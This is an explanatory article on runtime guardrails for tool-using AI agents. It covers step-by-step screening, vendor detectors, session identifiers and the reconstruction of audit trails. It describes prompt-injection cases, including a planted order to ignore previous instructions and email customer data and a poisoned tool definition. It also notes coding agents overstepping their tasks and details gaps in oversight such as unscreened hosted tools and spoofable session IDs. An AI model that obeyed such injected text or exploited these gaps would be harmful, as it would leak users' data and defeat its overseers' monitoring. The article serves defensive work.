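# Protecting AI agents at runtime: step-by-step screening, session identifiers, audit trails, and blocking versus logging

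## How a chat-based agent works and where it can be checked

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it call tools, such as a database lookup or an email function, repeatedly until it finishes a task. This program, called the harness, sends messages to the model, executes the tool calls it makes and returns the results. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, search the web and process documents. Because the tools have real effects, such as issuing a refund or deleting a file, developers add guardrails, which are checks outside the model that examine an input, output or action while the agent runs and return a verdict.

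Guardrails for agents are harder to build than filters for chatbots because an agent works in steps, and steps that look harmless individually can together produce a harmful result. Microsoft gave an example when it announced its Agent Control Specification, a proposed common format for such checks. An agent with an access token for the workplace chat service Slack can safely post a meeting summary, but posting through the same function with the same permissions becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. To catch this, a guardrail needs access to the earlier steps, which depends on how the chat interface under the agent works.

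### One run, step by step

A run is everything an agent does for one task, from the first message to the last action. Suppose a customer asks a retailer's support agent for the status of order #58291. (The order comes from an example in *Screening Agent Conversations*, documentation from Lakera, a company that sells guardrails.) Before the customer types anything, the developer has written a system message with standing instructions to answer shipping questions and never modify accounts. The developer has also supplied tool definitions, which give each function's name, a description in words and a schema of its arguments. One of the functions is `get_order_status`, which takes an order number.

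OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, divides the exchange between program and model into five steps. For this order they go as follows:

1. The harness sends the model the system message, the customer's question and the tool definitions.
2. The model returns a tool call, which consists of the name `get_order_status`, the argument 58291 and an identifier for this particular call.
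3. The harness runs the function against the retailer's database and gets a result, say "shipped, arriving Thursday".
4. The harness appends the tool call and the result to the message list and sends the whole list to the model in a second request.
5. The model returns an answer for the customer. If it returns another tool call instead, the harness goes back to step 3.

Step 2 doesn't touch the retailer's systems. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." It outputs a structured request, which another program has to carry out. Runtime checking depends on being able to intervene between the request and its execution. One response may contain several tool calls, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it does, so a check has to examine each one.

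By the end, the message list holds five entries, with the roles system, user, assistant (the tool call), tool (the result) and assistant again (the answer). Guardrails use the roles to decide which text to trust, but the labels differ between providers. Claude's interface has no tool role. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that the harness returns a result inside a message with the role "user", in a block that carries the call's identifier. A guardrail that treated all "user" text in Claude's interface as the customer's own words would mistake a database record or a web page for a customer's request.

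The list is also only as reliable as the harness that sends it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* says developers may include assistant messages that Claude never produced. This is a legitimate way to steer a model, but it means a message list alone does not prove what the model did.

### Each call starts from nothing

The model has no memory of step 2 at step 4. Anthropic describes its standard interface as stateless, so the harness sends the full history with every call. In the support run, the first request contains two messages and the second contains four. If the customer then asks a follow-up question, the third contains six.

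Each request contains everything the model needs, but the run is hard to follow from outside. The provider receives three requests, and no field links the third to the first. A separate guardrail service has the same problem. It could try to link requests by matching their histories, since each request repeats the one before, but this fails when the harness shortens a long history to fit the model's limits or gives part of the job to a subagent with its own message list. Microsoft designed its specification around this limit. Each check is independent, and the harness must pass in a snapshot containing whatever the policy needs to know about earlier tool calls or the sensitivity of data already read.

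Providers have started to offer ways to keep conversation history on their servers. OpenAI lets developers store a conversation, including its tool calls and their outputs, under a durable ID, or chain each response to the previous one by its ID. It saves response objects for 30 days by default. Both options belong to its newer Responses interface, which its flagship model GPT-6 Astra requires for tool calling. Developers using that interface can still resend the history themselves, and OpenAI's code samples for Astra include examples of both chaining and resending. Anthropic has a beta feature that keeps a thread on its servers, but the thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use.

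So a provider can link the calls of a run if the developer chooses a mode that allows it. An outside guardrail still depends on the harness to pass it an identifier, and someone investigating the run a week later can't use a thread that disappeared within an hour.

### Four moments and three places

Microsoft lists four points where Foundry, its platform for building agents, can scan an agent's work: user input, tool call, tool response and output. These points closely match the support run, and each check can prevent less than the one before it.

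| Moment | Where it falls in the support run | What a block there still prevents |
|---|---|---|
| User input | Before step 1 | The whole run |
| Proposed tool call | Between steps 2 and 3 | The action |
| Tool result | Between steps 3 and 4 | The model reading the result; the action has already happened |
| Final output | After step 5 | The customer seeing the answer; earlier actions stand |

The difference between the middle two rows hardly matters for an order lookup, but for a refund it determines whether the payment is stopped or only discovered afterwards. Checking only the final output, as one might with a chatbot, is weaker still. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on recording agent runs, points out that even a correct final answer does not show whether the tool calls were justified or where a failure began.

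Some designs include more checkpoints. Microsoft's specification has eight, adding one before and one after each model call, one at the agent's start-up, and one at its shutdown. The additional points help with identity checks and logging, but the four moments already cover the places where text or actions pass between the agent and the outside world.

A check can sit in three places:

- A network gateway is a relay between the harness and the model or tool servers, where it can inspect the traffic in both directions.
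- A check in the harness is code that runs between receiving a tool call and executing it.
- A check in the operating system, such as a container or sandbox, limits which files and network addresses the agent's processes can reach, whatever the model proposes.

The agentgateway project (2026) reports that its gateway covers the points before and after model calls and tool calls, which leaves start-up, first input, final output and shutdown to other components. For coding agents that run unattended, Willison's weblog (2026) advises relying on the operating system by running them in a container, virtual machine or sandbox with restricted outgoing network traffic. Checks in these different places complement each other. For agents that do security testing, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends both reviewing each sensitive tool call in the harness and setting independent file, network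 and identity boundaries.

A developer's harness cannot check every step as it happens. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search, web fetching and code execution, on its own servers. The model can search, read and search again within a single request, and these operations have usually finished before the harness receives anything. A check in the harness is then too late to stop the call or keep the fetched text from the model. The main exceptions are turns that pause partway and turns that also call one of the developer's own tools. Runs with several agents have other gaps. In OpenAI's software kit, input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain and output guardrails only for the agent that writes the final answer, so OpenAI tells developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

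### Verdicts and errors

A guardrail can return one of five verdicts. *Allow* lets the step proceed, and *block* stops it before it takes effect. *Hold* suspends the action or the run until a person or a second check decides. *Redact* removes or masks part of the content, such as a bank account number in an answer, and lets the rest through. *Log only* records the guardrail's finding but lets the step proceed.

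Products name these differently, and not all of them offer the full set. Microsoft's specification has allow, warn, deny and escalate, with redaction as an additional effect. Foundry has "annotate" and "annotate and block", but it supports only "annotate and block" for agents, so a developer using it cannot record a risk and let the agent continue.

Holding an action for approval requires the most supporting software. In OpenAI's example, a support agent proposes to cancel order 123. The software records an interruption instead of cancelling the order and returns the run's state, which the developer can store. Once someone approves or rejects the action, the same run resumes from that state, so a reviewer can take an afternoon to decide without the customer having to start again.

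A verdict does nothing until some component applies it. The enforcement point is the place where a verdict can stop an action before the action takes effect. In Microsoft's design, this is the host program, which receives the verdict and has to act on it.

A guardrail's false positive rate is the share of legitimate actions it flags. Its miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful actions it lets through. Suppose the support agent proposes 1,000 tool calls in a day, of which 980 are legitimate and 20 are harmful. If the guardrail flags 49 of the legitimate calls, its false positive rate is 49/980, or 5%. If it flags 15 of the harmful calls and lets the other 5 through, its miss rate is 5/20, or 25%.

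Neither number gives the share of alarms that are correct. In this example, only 15 of the guardrail's 64 alarms were correct, because legitimate calls are much more common than harmful ones. A guardrail that flags 5% of legitimate calls will also usually interrupt more than 5% of legitimate runs, since a run may contain many calls.

### Prompt injection and the three sources of harm

Prompt injection is text meant to make an agent follow someone else's instructions, placed in material the agent reads. In an example from Lakera's documentation, an agent looks up a customer's account, and the returned record ends with an order to ignore all previous instructions and email all customer data to an attacker. The harness appends the record to the message list like any other result, and the model reads the order along with everything else.

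Prompt injection works because language models don't separate instructions from data, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The post compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can reliably stop SQL injection because a database engine treats instructions and data differently, and a properly built query keeps them apart. A language model predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all the text so far. Role labels and warnings make an attack harder but don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data. David C concludes that there may never be a complete fix, and that designers should put more effort into limiting what a model can do after a successful attack than into keeping hostile text away from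 it.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. One email that outside researchers reported in 2025 looked like an ordinary follow-up about restructuring materials. It mentioned in passing that the reader's assistant had full authorization to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In testing with one particular user request, the attack worked half the time.

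OpenAI says that filters on incoming text usually miss fully developed attacks of this sort, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. This is OpenAI's judgment, and it gives no detection rates to support it. The reasoning is still sound, and it favors checking the proposed tool call. An attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and a capability that can do damage, such as sending data to a third party. A support agent has a limited number of ways to send data out, so these are easier to check than the endless ways an attacker could word the influence.

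Harm can come from the user as well as from an outsider's instructions. For example, a customer might falsely claim that a refund never went through. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, classes malicious text that a user types as "direct" prompt injection. Treating this as misuse is clearer, since the agent is there to follow the user's instructions.

An agent can also exceed its task without an attacker being involved. Engineers at Anthropic describe cases where a coding agent mistakes a shared resource for a test resource, or someone else's code branch for its own. They tuned the classifier that checks the agent's actions to catch such mistakes and overeager behavior, because internal testing had produced specific examples of both.

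NIST, the US standards institute, classifies the sources of harm differently. Its request for public comment on agent security, published on January 8 (Federal Register, 2026), separates hostile data, models that someone has compromised (by poisoning their training data, for instance) and models that do harm without any hostile input. That scheme suits an institute concerned with the security of the system, and it has no category for misuse by an ordinary user. The division into outsider, user and agent is more practical for guardrails, because each calls for a different comparison.

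A guardrail that has access to both the user's request and the agent's proposed action can detect when an outsider's text has redirected the agent, because the action no longer matches the request. If the user is the problem, the two do match, and only a rule about what users may have, such as a cap on refunds, will catch the action. When an agent exceeds its task, the input may contain nothing for a filter to catch. In Lakera's version of the order #58291 conversation, the customer asks only for the order's status, and the model responds with a call that would export a customer's bank and social security numbers to an outside email address. The question was harmless and no tool had run yet, so the proposed call is the first sign of trouble.

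## How a guardrail screens each step: evidence from technical specifications

To stop the agent in the order #58291 conversation, a guardrail has to recognize that a question about an order's status does not call for an export of customer records. The security company Check Point sells a screening service, AI Guardrails (formerly Lakera Guard), that makes this judgment, and its documentation is detailed enough to follow the check field by field. The documentation is good evidence of which text the service is meant to examine, when, and what it should return. It is poor evidence of how well the service works, because the vendor chose the examples and wrote the expected answers.

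### How roles determine what gets screened

At each step of a run, the harness sends the service a copy of the message list, normally with the tool definitions. The role of each message determines how the service treats it. Lakera's screening guide lists these treatments:

| Role or field | What it carries | Checks available |
|---|---|---|
| System and developer messages | The developer's instructions | None |
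| User messages | The user's input | Prompt attacks, harmful content, data leaks, malicious links |
| Assistant messages: text | The model's answers | The same as for user messages |
| Assistant messages: tool calls | Proposed actions | Data leaks in the arguments, dangerous deviation, lists of allowed or denied tools |
| Tool messages | Results from tools | The same as for user messages |
| Tool definitions (a separate field) | Descriptions of the available tools | Prompt attacks |

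The developer's policy determines which of these checks run. If the service returns no results for a message, the policy had no check enabled for it, so a lack of results in the log doesn't mean the message passed.

The service treats system and developer messages as trusted because they hold the developer's own instructions. Check Point's *Guard API Endpoint* adds that the most common attack imitates system instructions, so a detector that screened the genuine ones would often flag them. This trust depends entirely on the message's label, so if a harness copies a web page or a customer's saved notes into the system message, the service treats that text as the developer's. A harness built on Claude's interface also has to relabel tool results before sending them for screening, because that interface puts them inside user messages.

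Tool definitions don't get the same trust. Many agents load them from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The definitions also act as instructions to the model. In Lakera's example, the description of a weather tool contains an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and pass the contents in the "city" argument. A poisoned definition like this can influence the model for as long as the tool is available. If the policy turns this check on, the service therefore screens every definition each time the harness sends it. It examines the whole definition because an attacker can hide instructions in any field.

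Exemptions leave a gap in this check. When the detector wrongly flags a legitimate tool, the developer can exempt it, and the service then recognizes the tool by its name and description alone. The exemption ends if the description is edited but survives edits to the parameters, so whoever controls an exempted tool could put new instructions into a parameter and the detector would skip them.

### The last-interaction rule

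The service screens only the last interaction in the message list. It can use earlier messages as context, for example to determine what the user asked for, but it raises no alarms about them. Each request repeats the history, so if the service also screened earlier messages, one hostile sentence in a tool result would set off an alarm at every later check. Screening only the last interaction means the alarm comes at the step where the harness can still act.

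The rule assumes that the harness requested a check at every earlier step. Lakera illustrates it with a question about the weather in London. The message list, numbered from 0, contains:

- 0: the system message
- 1: the user's question
- 2: the model's call to `get_weather`
- 3: the tool's result
- 4: the model's answer

If the harness sends this list, the service examines messages 3 and 4 and treats the tool call in message 2 as history. If the harness checks only at the end of the turn, the tool call is therefore never screened, even in later requests. This is harmless for a weather lookup, but if an agent exported customer records in message 2 and then gave an ordinary answer in message 4, the service would examine only that answer and the tool's result, which might just say "done".

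For chatbots, Check Point's *AI Guardrails Integration Guide* recommends a single screening request after the model has answered, covering the input and output together. For agents, it recommends screening each step and loop, including every proposed tool call before it runs. Developers could easily add tools to a chatbot without changing its screening, which would leave the tool calls unchecked.

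### The order-status example

In Lakera's example, the harness sends the guardrail three messages and a tool definition after the model proposes a tool call but before the call runs. The system message forbids sharing customer records with anyone, and the user message asks about an order. The assistant message contains only a call to `export_customer_records`, with the customer's details and an outside email address as its arguments.

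The service flags the request and reports three detections, all on this tool call. Two come from the data leakage check, which found the bank account number and the social security number in the arguments. The other comes from the Dangerous Deviation detector, which compares the proposed action with the conversation. According to Check Point's *Agent Behavior Defense*, it flags a call only if both of these conditions hold:

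1. The action is dangerous. It sends sensitive data to an unauthorized destination, widens someone's access or privileges, or destroys persistent resources.
2. Nothing in the trusted messages warrants the action. For this test, the trusted messages are those with the system and user roles. Instructions in tool results never count.

A call to `get_order_status` passes because it is harmless and serves the request. A call to `load_branding_theme` also passes because it is harmless, although it has nothing to do with the customer's question. The export does not pass because it is both dangerous and unrelated to the question.

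Under the second condition, a customer record can't authorize an export, however persuasively an attacker words it. Experiments are needed to show whether the detector applies its rule correctly to a clever attack.

The definition also omits some harmful actions. An unrequested refund costs the retailer money but doesn't leak data, widen access or destroy anything, so the guardrail would allow it, as I read Check Point's three categories.

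A malicious user can provide the justification for a tool call by asking for it in a user message, as when a customer requests someone else's records. For such cases, the service has a fixed list of denied tools and flags every call to them, regardless of what the conversation contains.

The test also depends on the history it receives. Check Point advises developers to pass reference documents as additional user messages. The service screens these for prompt attacks, but the user role no longer distinguishes a document's instructions from the customer's. Passing documents as tool results would avoid the problem. Shortening the history can cause the opposite error, in which a legitimate call appears unauthorized. Bifrost's *Check Point's AI Agent Security*, the manual for a gateway that connects to the service, describes a setting that sends only a chosen number of recent turns. If the customer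 approved an action before those turns, the detector would not see the approval.

Check Point's *AI Agent Security Early Access* (2026), the launch announcement from June, describes an earlier, broader version of the detector. Called "Off-Task Action", it flagged tool calls that were inconsistent with the user's intent, even if they were harmless. It would have covered both the unrequested refund and the harmless branding theme. The current detector is in beta, and Check Point says it is set to keep false alarms low, even if it misses some marginal cases. The company also claims that customers typically see a false positive rate below 0.5% after calibration. It gives no miss rate, which is needed to interpret this figure, since a guardrail that never flagged anything would have a false positive rate of zero.

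### What the agent gets back

With its verdict, the service can return an explanation that includes a fixed code for dashboards, a sentence for the user, advice for the developer and guidance for the agent. In the order example, the agent's guidance is to try to finish the task without sending data outside, and to ask the user to confirm the destination if sending is necessary.

The harness can add this guidance to the message list so that the agent can return to the question about the order. A bare refusal would give the agent less guidance. If the agent asks about the export and the customer agrees, that agreement is a user message, so it can justify the call when the agent proposes it again. The protection then depends on whether the customer notices that the email address is wrong.

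The harness still has to enforce the verdict. (In the service's "detect" setting, even the main flag stays false, so that developers can observe detections without blocking anything.)

### What a check can see from each place

A guardrail can judge a tool call only if another component sends it the call. A gateway can do this for many applications without changes to each one, but gateways differ in what they forward. Apache APISIX's *ai-lakera-guard* documents a plugin that connects an open-source gateway to Check Point's service. By default, the plugin sends only the prompt for screening. Developers can have it send the model's replies too, but it never sends the arguments of tool calls. If a reply contains only a tool call, as with the export in the order example, the plugin releases it without scanning it.

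Bifrost's gateway connects to the same service and does convert standard function calls and tool results into the format that the service screens, so it can have the export checked before the harness receives it. It doesn't convert traffic that goes directly to MCP servers or between agents. A company that reports running Check Point's guardrail at its gateway may not be checking actions, depending on which gateway it uses.

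Screening replies at a gateway also delays streamed answers, because both products, when set to block, hold back the whole reply until they have screened it. The harness may mix the user's words with other instructions before they reach the gateway, which Check Point warns can cause false alarms.

A hook in the harness can check actions more directly, because it runs after the model proposes an action and before the harness executes it. Anthropic's software kit for agents offers such a hook, and Anthropic's example uses it to stop the Write and Edit tools from changing a file named `.env`, where developers often keep passwords. The hook doesn't run if the model writes the same file with a shell command, because a hook tied to particular tools doesn't cover others that can produce the same effect. For shell commands, Anthropic refers developers to the sandbox settings, which restrict access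 to the file itself. The example also misses Windows paths, because they use backslashes.

When another company runs the agent's loop, the developer's code may have access to the call but not the conversation. In *Securing AI agents*, a post for the monitoring company Datadog, Matsuzaki tried one attack on two setups. The user asked for a summary of a GitHub issue that contained a hidden instruction to fetch a secret and include it in the reply.

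In the first setup, Amazon ran the loop through its Bedrock Agents service. The developer's code received only the parameters of the current call, so it could detect the secret in a tool's output but couldn't determine whether the user's request justified fetching it. Check Point's deviation test would not work there because it needs the conversation. In the second setup, Matsuzaki's own program ran the loop and sent the conversation to Datadog's guardrail, which flagged the hidden instruction, the call for the secret and the final answer.

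Datadog sells the guardrail in the second setup. Matsuzaki had switched blocking off in both setups, so the demonstration compares what each check could detect in a single attack. It also suggests that developers might skip checks to avoid delays, since the six evaluations in the second setup took 1.5 to 2.2 seconds each, or about 10 seconds in total.

A guardrail in the right place can still act too late. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for the OpenAI Agents SDK (the company's software kit for building agents), explains that input guardrails run alongside the model by default. This saves time, but the agent may already have run tools by the time a guardrail flags the input. Developers can change a setting to make the model wait for the check to finish.

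### Hosted tools that a wrapper cannot refuse

Some tools never pass through the developer's code, so a wrapper there cannot block them. *How do I secure an OpenAI Agents SDK agent?*, from Arcjet, another guardrail vendor, documents this limit for Arcjet's own product, which wraps functions that the developer has written. When the verdict is to deny, the original function never runs. The wrapper cannot block hosted tools such as web search, file search and the code interpreter. The SDK emits events when a tool starts and ends, but code that receives these events can only observe them. An agent whose `lookup_order` function is wrapped can therefore still send data out through a web search, because the search query can contain whatever the agent has read.

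OpenAI states that its tool guardrails apply to function tools but not to hosted tools. Hosted tools run on the model's servers, according to OpenAI's *ツール*, a Japanese edition of its guide to tools, so the developer has no local function for a guardrail to wrap. OpenAI's *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026) says that OpenAI doesn't execute tools for developers, which is true only of tools like the functions in that guide.

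Arcjet's list of tools it cannot refuse also includes several that developers can control in other ways. Shell, file-patching and computer-use tools bypass OpenAI's tool guardrails as well, but OpenAI's *Using tools* advises developers to keep the programs that carry out these actions in their own environment, where they can add a check or confine the program to a sandbox. For MCP tools, coverage depends on where the server runs. A later comparison by Arcjet, based on OpenAI's documentation as of September 25, 2026, reports that OpenAI's guardrails can attach to tools from local MCP servers, which Arcjet's wrapper cannot cover.

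| Tool in the OpenAI Agents SDK | Can OpenAI's tool guardrails refuse a call? | Other controls |
|---|---|---|
| Functions the developer wrote | Yes | Approval before the call |
| Tools from local MCP servers | Yes, if configured | Checks on the server |
| Local shell, patch and computer-use tools | No | Checks in the developer's environment, a sandbox |
| Hosted MCP tools | No | An approval setting |
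| Hosted web search, file search and code interpreter | No | Leaving the tool off the agent |

OpenAI's *ガードレール*, a Japanese edition of the guardrails page, explains that tool guardrails don't apply to a handoff, in which one agent passes the conversation to another. A handoff appears to the model as a tool call, but the software handles it differently. Tool guardrails still run on the receiving agent's function tools if the developer has attached them to those tools.

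Arcjet argues that an approval setting is not a security policy, because it only suspends a call until a person decides. OpenAI, however, says "a person or policy" can decide, and in its example the developer's own code approves the suspended call. That code could run a guardrail check first, so an approval setting can serve as an enforcement point for hosted MCP tools, which a wrapper cannot reach.

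These documents describe no comparable control for hosted web search. Anthropic's desktop application similarly separates searching from fetching when a company runs it through an outside inference provider, which hosts the model. According to Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch*, the provider executes searches, while the sandbox's list of permitted network addresses controls which pages the application can fetch. A developer who needs to refuse individual searches can replace the hosted tool with their own search function, so that each query passes through the harness first.

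## How session identifiers turn separate calls into a reconstructed run

A guardrail that checks every step of an agent's run receives each step as a separate request. To establish that the agent read a customer's record before it sent an email, the guardrail or a later reviewer has to link those requests. Usually, the harness attaches a session identifier to each call, a value that lets other software group calls from the same run.

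### What each identifier joins

Products attach identifiers at six levels:

| Identifier | What shares one value | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Everything one person asks for, in any conversation | Find repeated misuse |
| Conversation | All turns until the user starts afresh | Follow a request and its follow-ups |
| Run | All work on one task, including work by subagents | Find everything that the task caused |
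| Reasoning chain | The model calls and tool calls of one agent in the run | Separate a subagent's steps from its parent's |
| Operation (span) | One model call or one tool execution | Measure how long it took and whether it failed |
| Tool call | A proposed call and its result | Establish what the call returned |

A conversation can contain several runs, for example when a customer asks about an order and later requests a refund. A run contains several reasoning chains if the agent gives part of the job to subagents. The chat format requires only the tool call identifier, which pairs each result with its call. The other five identifiers are present only if the developer adds them.

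### The same names at different levels

Check Point's screening service accepts an optional `conversation_id` with each request, according to Lakera's *Screen content for threats*. The harness should send the same value on every turn and a new one when the conversation resets. The service checks only that the value has 1 to 512 characters from a fixed set.

Developers can also attach any metadata, typically a session ID and a user ID. Lakera's *Metadata* recommends `conversation_id` for grouping related requests, but reviewers can't yet filter by it in Check Point's platform, and the service omits it from exports to a company's security monitoring system. Developers who use `conversation_id` and want searchable logs therefore also have to send a session ID in the metadata.

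The security company CrowdStrike offers a similar service, AIDR. According to CrowdStrike's *APIs*, its screening endpoint is stateless. In March 2026 Lapine, writing for CrowdStrike, announced an optional `span_id` that links requests in the logs. The name is misleading, because a span in most tracing systems is a single operation. Here, the developer chooses whether one `span_id` covers the input and output checks of one turn or of every turn in a conversation, and a reviewer needs to know that choice to interpret the field.

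NVIDIA's Dynamo, software for running models on servers, gives each reasoning chain its own identifier. NVIDIA's *Session IDs* says that a planner and each of its research subagents have separate session IDs. A subagent can also send its parent's ID so that other tools can rebuild the tree of sessions. Dynamo also translates the identifiers that some coding agents already send. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code sends a session ID for the main agent and a separate agent ID for each subagent. If a top-level subagent has no parent agent ID, Dynamo uses the main session's ID as its parent.

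This scheme has no field for the whole run, so a reader of the log has to follow parent IDs upward until reaching an agent without one. NVIDIA's *Agent Context* appears to describe an earlier version, which used `session_id` for the whole run and `trajectory_id` for each chain. In that version, a subagent that lost its parent ID would still have had the right run's `session_id`, but in the current one it looks like an independent agent.

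OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, could reduce this confusion. It records each operation as a span with a start time, an end time and a link to the span that started it. A tree of linked spans is called a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends the format to agents. The field `gen_ai.conversation.id` groups all the traces and spans of one agent conversation, according to Honeycomb, a monitoring company that reads this format.

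Honeycomb advises that the calling agent record the handoff to a subagent and that the subagent record its own model and tool calls under its own name. That way, the handoff appears in the log even if the subagent records nothing.

*Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, a proposal in the issue tracker of the web publishing project Drupal, describes the problems caused by having no common field. Drupal's developers had put thread identifiers into free-form tags with undocumented prefixes, so every dashboard or debugger had to parse the prefixes itself. One change then introduced a new prefix that no existing tool could read. The proposal would move these tags to the OpenTelemetry fields.

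Those fields are still changing. In April 2026 OpenTelemetry labelled its convention for model calls "Development". A review of the conventions by the database company Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, and version 1.41 split the span for invoking an agent into two kinds. Software that reads a year of logs may have to handle several versions.

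OpenAI links the calls for developers who keep conversations on its servers. It keeps stored responses for 30 days by default, but keeps conversation objects until the developer deletes them. Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. For them, OpenAI treats the setting that stores a response as off, even if a request turns it on. The agreement does not cover conversation objects, which may still hold content, so a company that wants both zero retention and a usable history has to keep the history itself.

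### Rebuilding a run from its records

Suppose a gateway logs every model call, with the message list that the harness sent and the response that came back. Software can rebuild the flow, the ordered graph of messages, tool calls and results, as follows:

1. Group the records by session identifier.
2. Discard duplicate records. Then compare each message list with the earlier lists in its group and keep only what follows the part they share.
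3. Order the events. Within one chain, a list that extends another came later, and every tool call came before its result. Use clock times only where these rules leave the order open.
4. Match each result to its call by the tool call identifier.
5. Attach each subagent to its parent through the parent ID, and if possible to the particular call that started it.
6. Mark the gaps, such as a call without a result, a subagent whose parent is absent or a message that no earlier record explains.

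The records below are invented. A customer reports that order #58291 never arrived. The planner (session ID P) looks up the customer and starts a subagent (session ID S) to contact the carrier. The labels c1 to c5 identify tool calls.

| Record | Arrival | Session | Parent | Messages sent | Newest message | Model's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:01 | P | none | 2 | Customer's report | c1: `get_customer_record` |
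| 2 | 10:00:04 | P | none | 4 | Result of c1 | c2: `start_subagent` |
| 3 | 10:00:06 | S | P | 2 | Task from the planner | c3: `find_carrier_contact` |
| 4 | 10:00:07 | P | none | 4 | Result of c1 | c2: `start_subagent` |
| 5 | 10:00:12 | S | P | 6 | Result of c4 | Report to the planner |
| 6 | 10:00:13 | S | P | 4 | Result of c3 | c4: `send_email` |
| 7 | 10:00:15 | P | none | 6 | Result of c2 | Answer to the customer |
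| 8 | 10:02:30 | P | none | 8 | Customer's refund request | c5: `issue_refund` |

Grouping puts records 1, 2, 4, 7 and 8 under the planner and records 3, 5 and 6 under the subagent. Record 4 is a copy of record 2 because both contain the same call identifier. If the model had made a second attempt, that call would have a new identifier. Copies are common when a logging system retries a delivery. Runlayer, a company that sells session monitoring for agents, warns that its exports can contain the same event twice. It tells customers to identify copies by the combination of session ID, event ID and part number, since two sessions can use the same event ID for different events.

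The log holds 44 entries, which are the 36 messages in the eight requests plus the eight responses. After the software removes the duplicate record and the repeated history, 16 entries remain.

Record 5 arrived before record 6, but its message list contains all of record 6's messages plus two more, so record 6 comes first in the run. The subagent's parent ID identifies the planner. The planner started only one subagent, so that subagent belongs under call c2. If the planner had started two, the parent ID would not show which call started which subagent, and the software would have to compare each subagent's task with the arguments of the calls.

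The resulting flow is:

```
PLANNER (P)
 |
 +-- report of a missing order
 +-- c1 get_customer_record --> name, address, order
 +-- c2 start_subagent
 |     |
 |     +-- SUBAGENT (S)
 |           +-- c3 find_carrier_contact --> email address
 |           +-- c4 send_email --> sent
 |           +-- report, returned as the result of c2
 |
 +-- answer about the carrier's search
 +-- request for a refund
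 +-- c5 issue_refund --> [GAP: no result recorded]
```

The gap at c5 could mean that a guardrail held the refund, that the harness crashed after paying it, or that a later record is missing. These cases look the same in the model's log, so a reviewer would have to check the payment system.

Repeated history wastes storage, but it can also replace a lost record. If record 6 had disappeared, the list in record 5 would still contain the call to `send_email`, and step 2 would recover it. CrowdStrike's service avoids reanalyzing the full history. If the last message is from the assistant, it analyzes only that message. Otherwise, it analyzes everything since the previous assistant message. It includes system messages in both cases. For record 5, this rule covers the result of the email call but skips the call itself. Like Check Point's last-interaction rule, it relies on the service having already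 analyzed every earlier turn.

### How the links fail

Identifiers go missing when a model call starts outside the code that sets them. NVIDIA tells developers to pass the identifiers through thread pools, subprocesses and subagent launches, because each can make its own model calls. A default value can make the problem worse. CrowdStrike records a missing user as "unknown", so software that groups by user would merge the activity of everyone without an ID.

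Some gaps arise later, when a product collects the events. Runlayer doesn't store coding-tool events that it can't match to a known type, and its exports omit events from periods when an administrator had switched collection off. The repeated history may still reveal such a gap if another record in the same chain survives.

If the harness clears the message list after a task but keeps the old session ID, two unrelated tasks look like one run. A reviewer might conclude that the agent emailed data from a record that was no longer in its context. They can spot the error by comparing the message lists, because the second task's first list shares only the system message with the list before it. Drupal's thread tag had a milder form of this problem. Parent and subagent calls carried the same value, which placed them in one run without showing which agent did what.

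Steps that run in parallel are harder to put in order. Suppose the planner starts two subagents at once, and one reads a customer record while the other sends an email. Neither subagent's message list contains the other's steps, so they can only be ordered by timestamp, and the clocks on two machines may differ by more than the time between the events. Log systems also add delays. Runlayer files events by the date they arrive, which can differ from the event's own timestamp, and tells customers to use that timestamp for analysis.

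The order may not matter if the two subagents exchanged no information. But if they shared a file or database, the data could have passed from the reader to the sender, and the reviewer would also need the log for that file or database.

When a harness summarizes a long history to save space, the comparison in step 2 fails because the new list is shorter than the old one and opens with text that appears in no earlier list. A session ID still links the two lists, but the software has to treat the summary as a boundary and stop using list length to order records across it. It also has to store the summary, because the model then works from it instead of the original messages.

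The most serious weakness is that the client usually chooses the identifier. Check Point's service rejects a badly formed `conversation_id` but accepts a false one that is well formed. In the support example, the retailer's server sets the ID and the customer has no access to it. But when a coding agent runs on an employee's laptop, someone who controls the machine may be able to change what the harness sends. They could make each step look like the start of a new session by sending a new ID with every call, or add their own actions to a colleague's record by copying that colleague's ID.

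Developers can prevent this by having a gateway issue the session ID after login and reject an ID that belongs to a different user. Otherwise, the ID records only what the client claimed about the session.

### Linking calls when no identifier was sent

If no one sent an identifier, a gateway can still link calls by looking for repeated messages. Request B probably continues request A if B's message list begins with A's complete list, followed by the model's response to A. The gateway can check this without keeping the text by storing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the messages, for each list it has seen.

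The response is an important part of the test because different conversations can start with identical requests, as when a hundred customers ask "Where is my order?" under the same system message. The responses differ if they contain tool calls, because each call has its own identifier. In the table, record 2's list includes c1, which ties it to record 1 and to no other conversation.

This method lets a gateway that logs both requests and responses recover the order of calls in a single chain, even without reliable clocks. It can also detect a fork, where two requests share a history and then diverge because the harness retried a step or the user edited a question. Small edits can break the comparison, however. If the harness writes the current time into the system message, no two message lists will start the same way, so the gateway has to leave that message out when comparing them.

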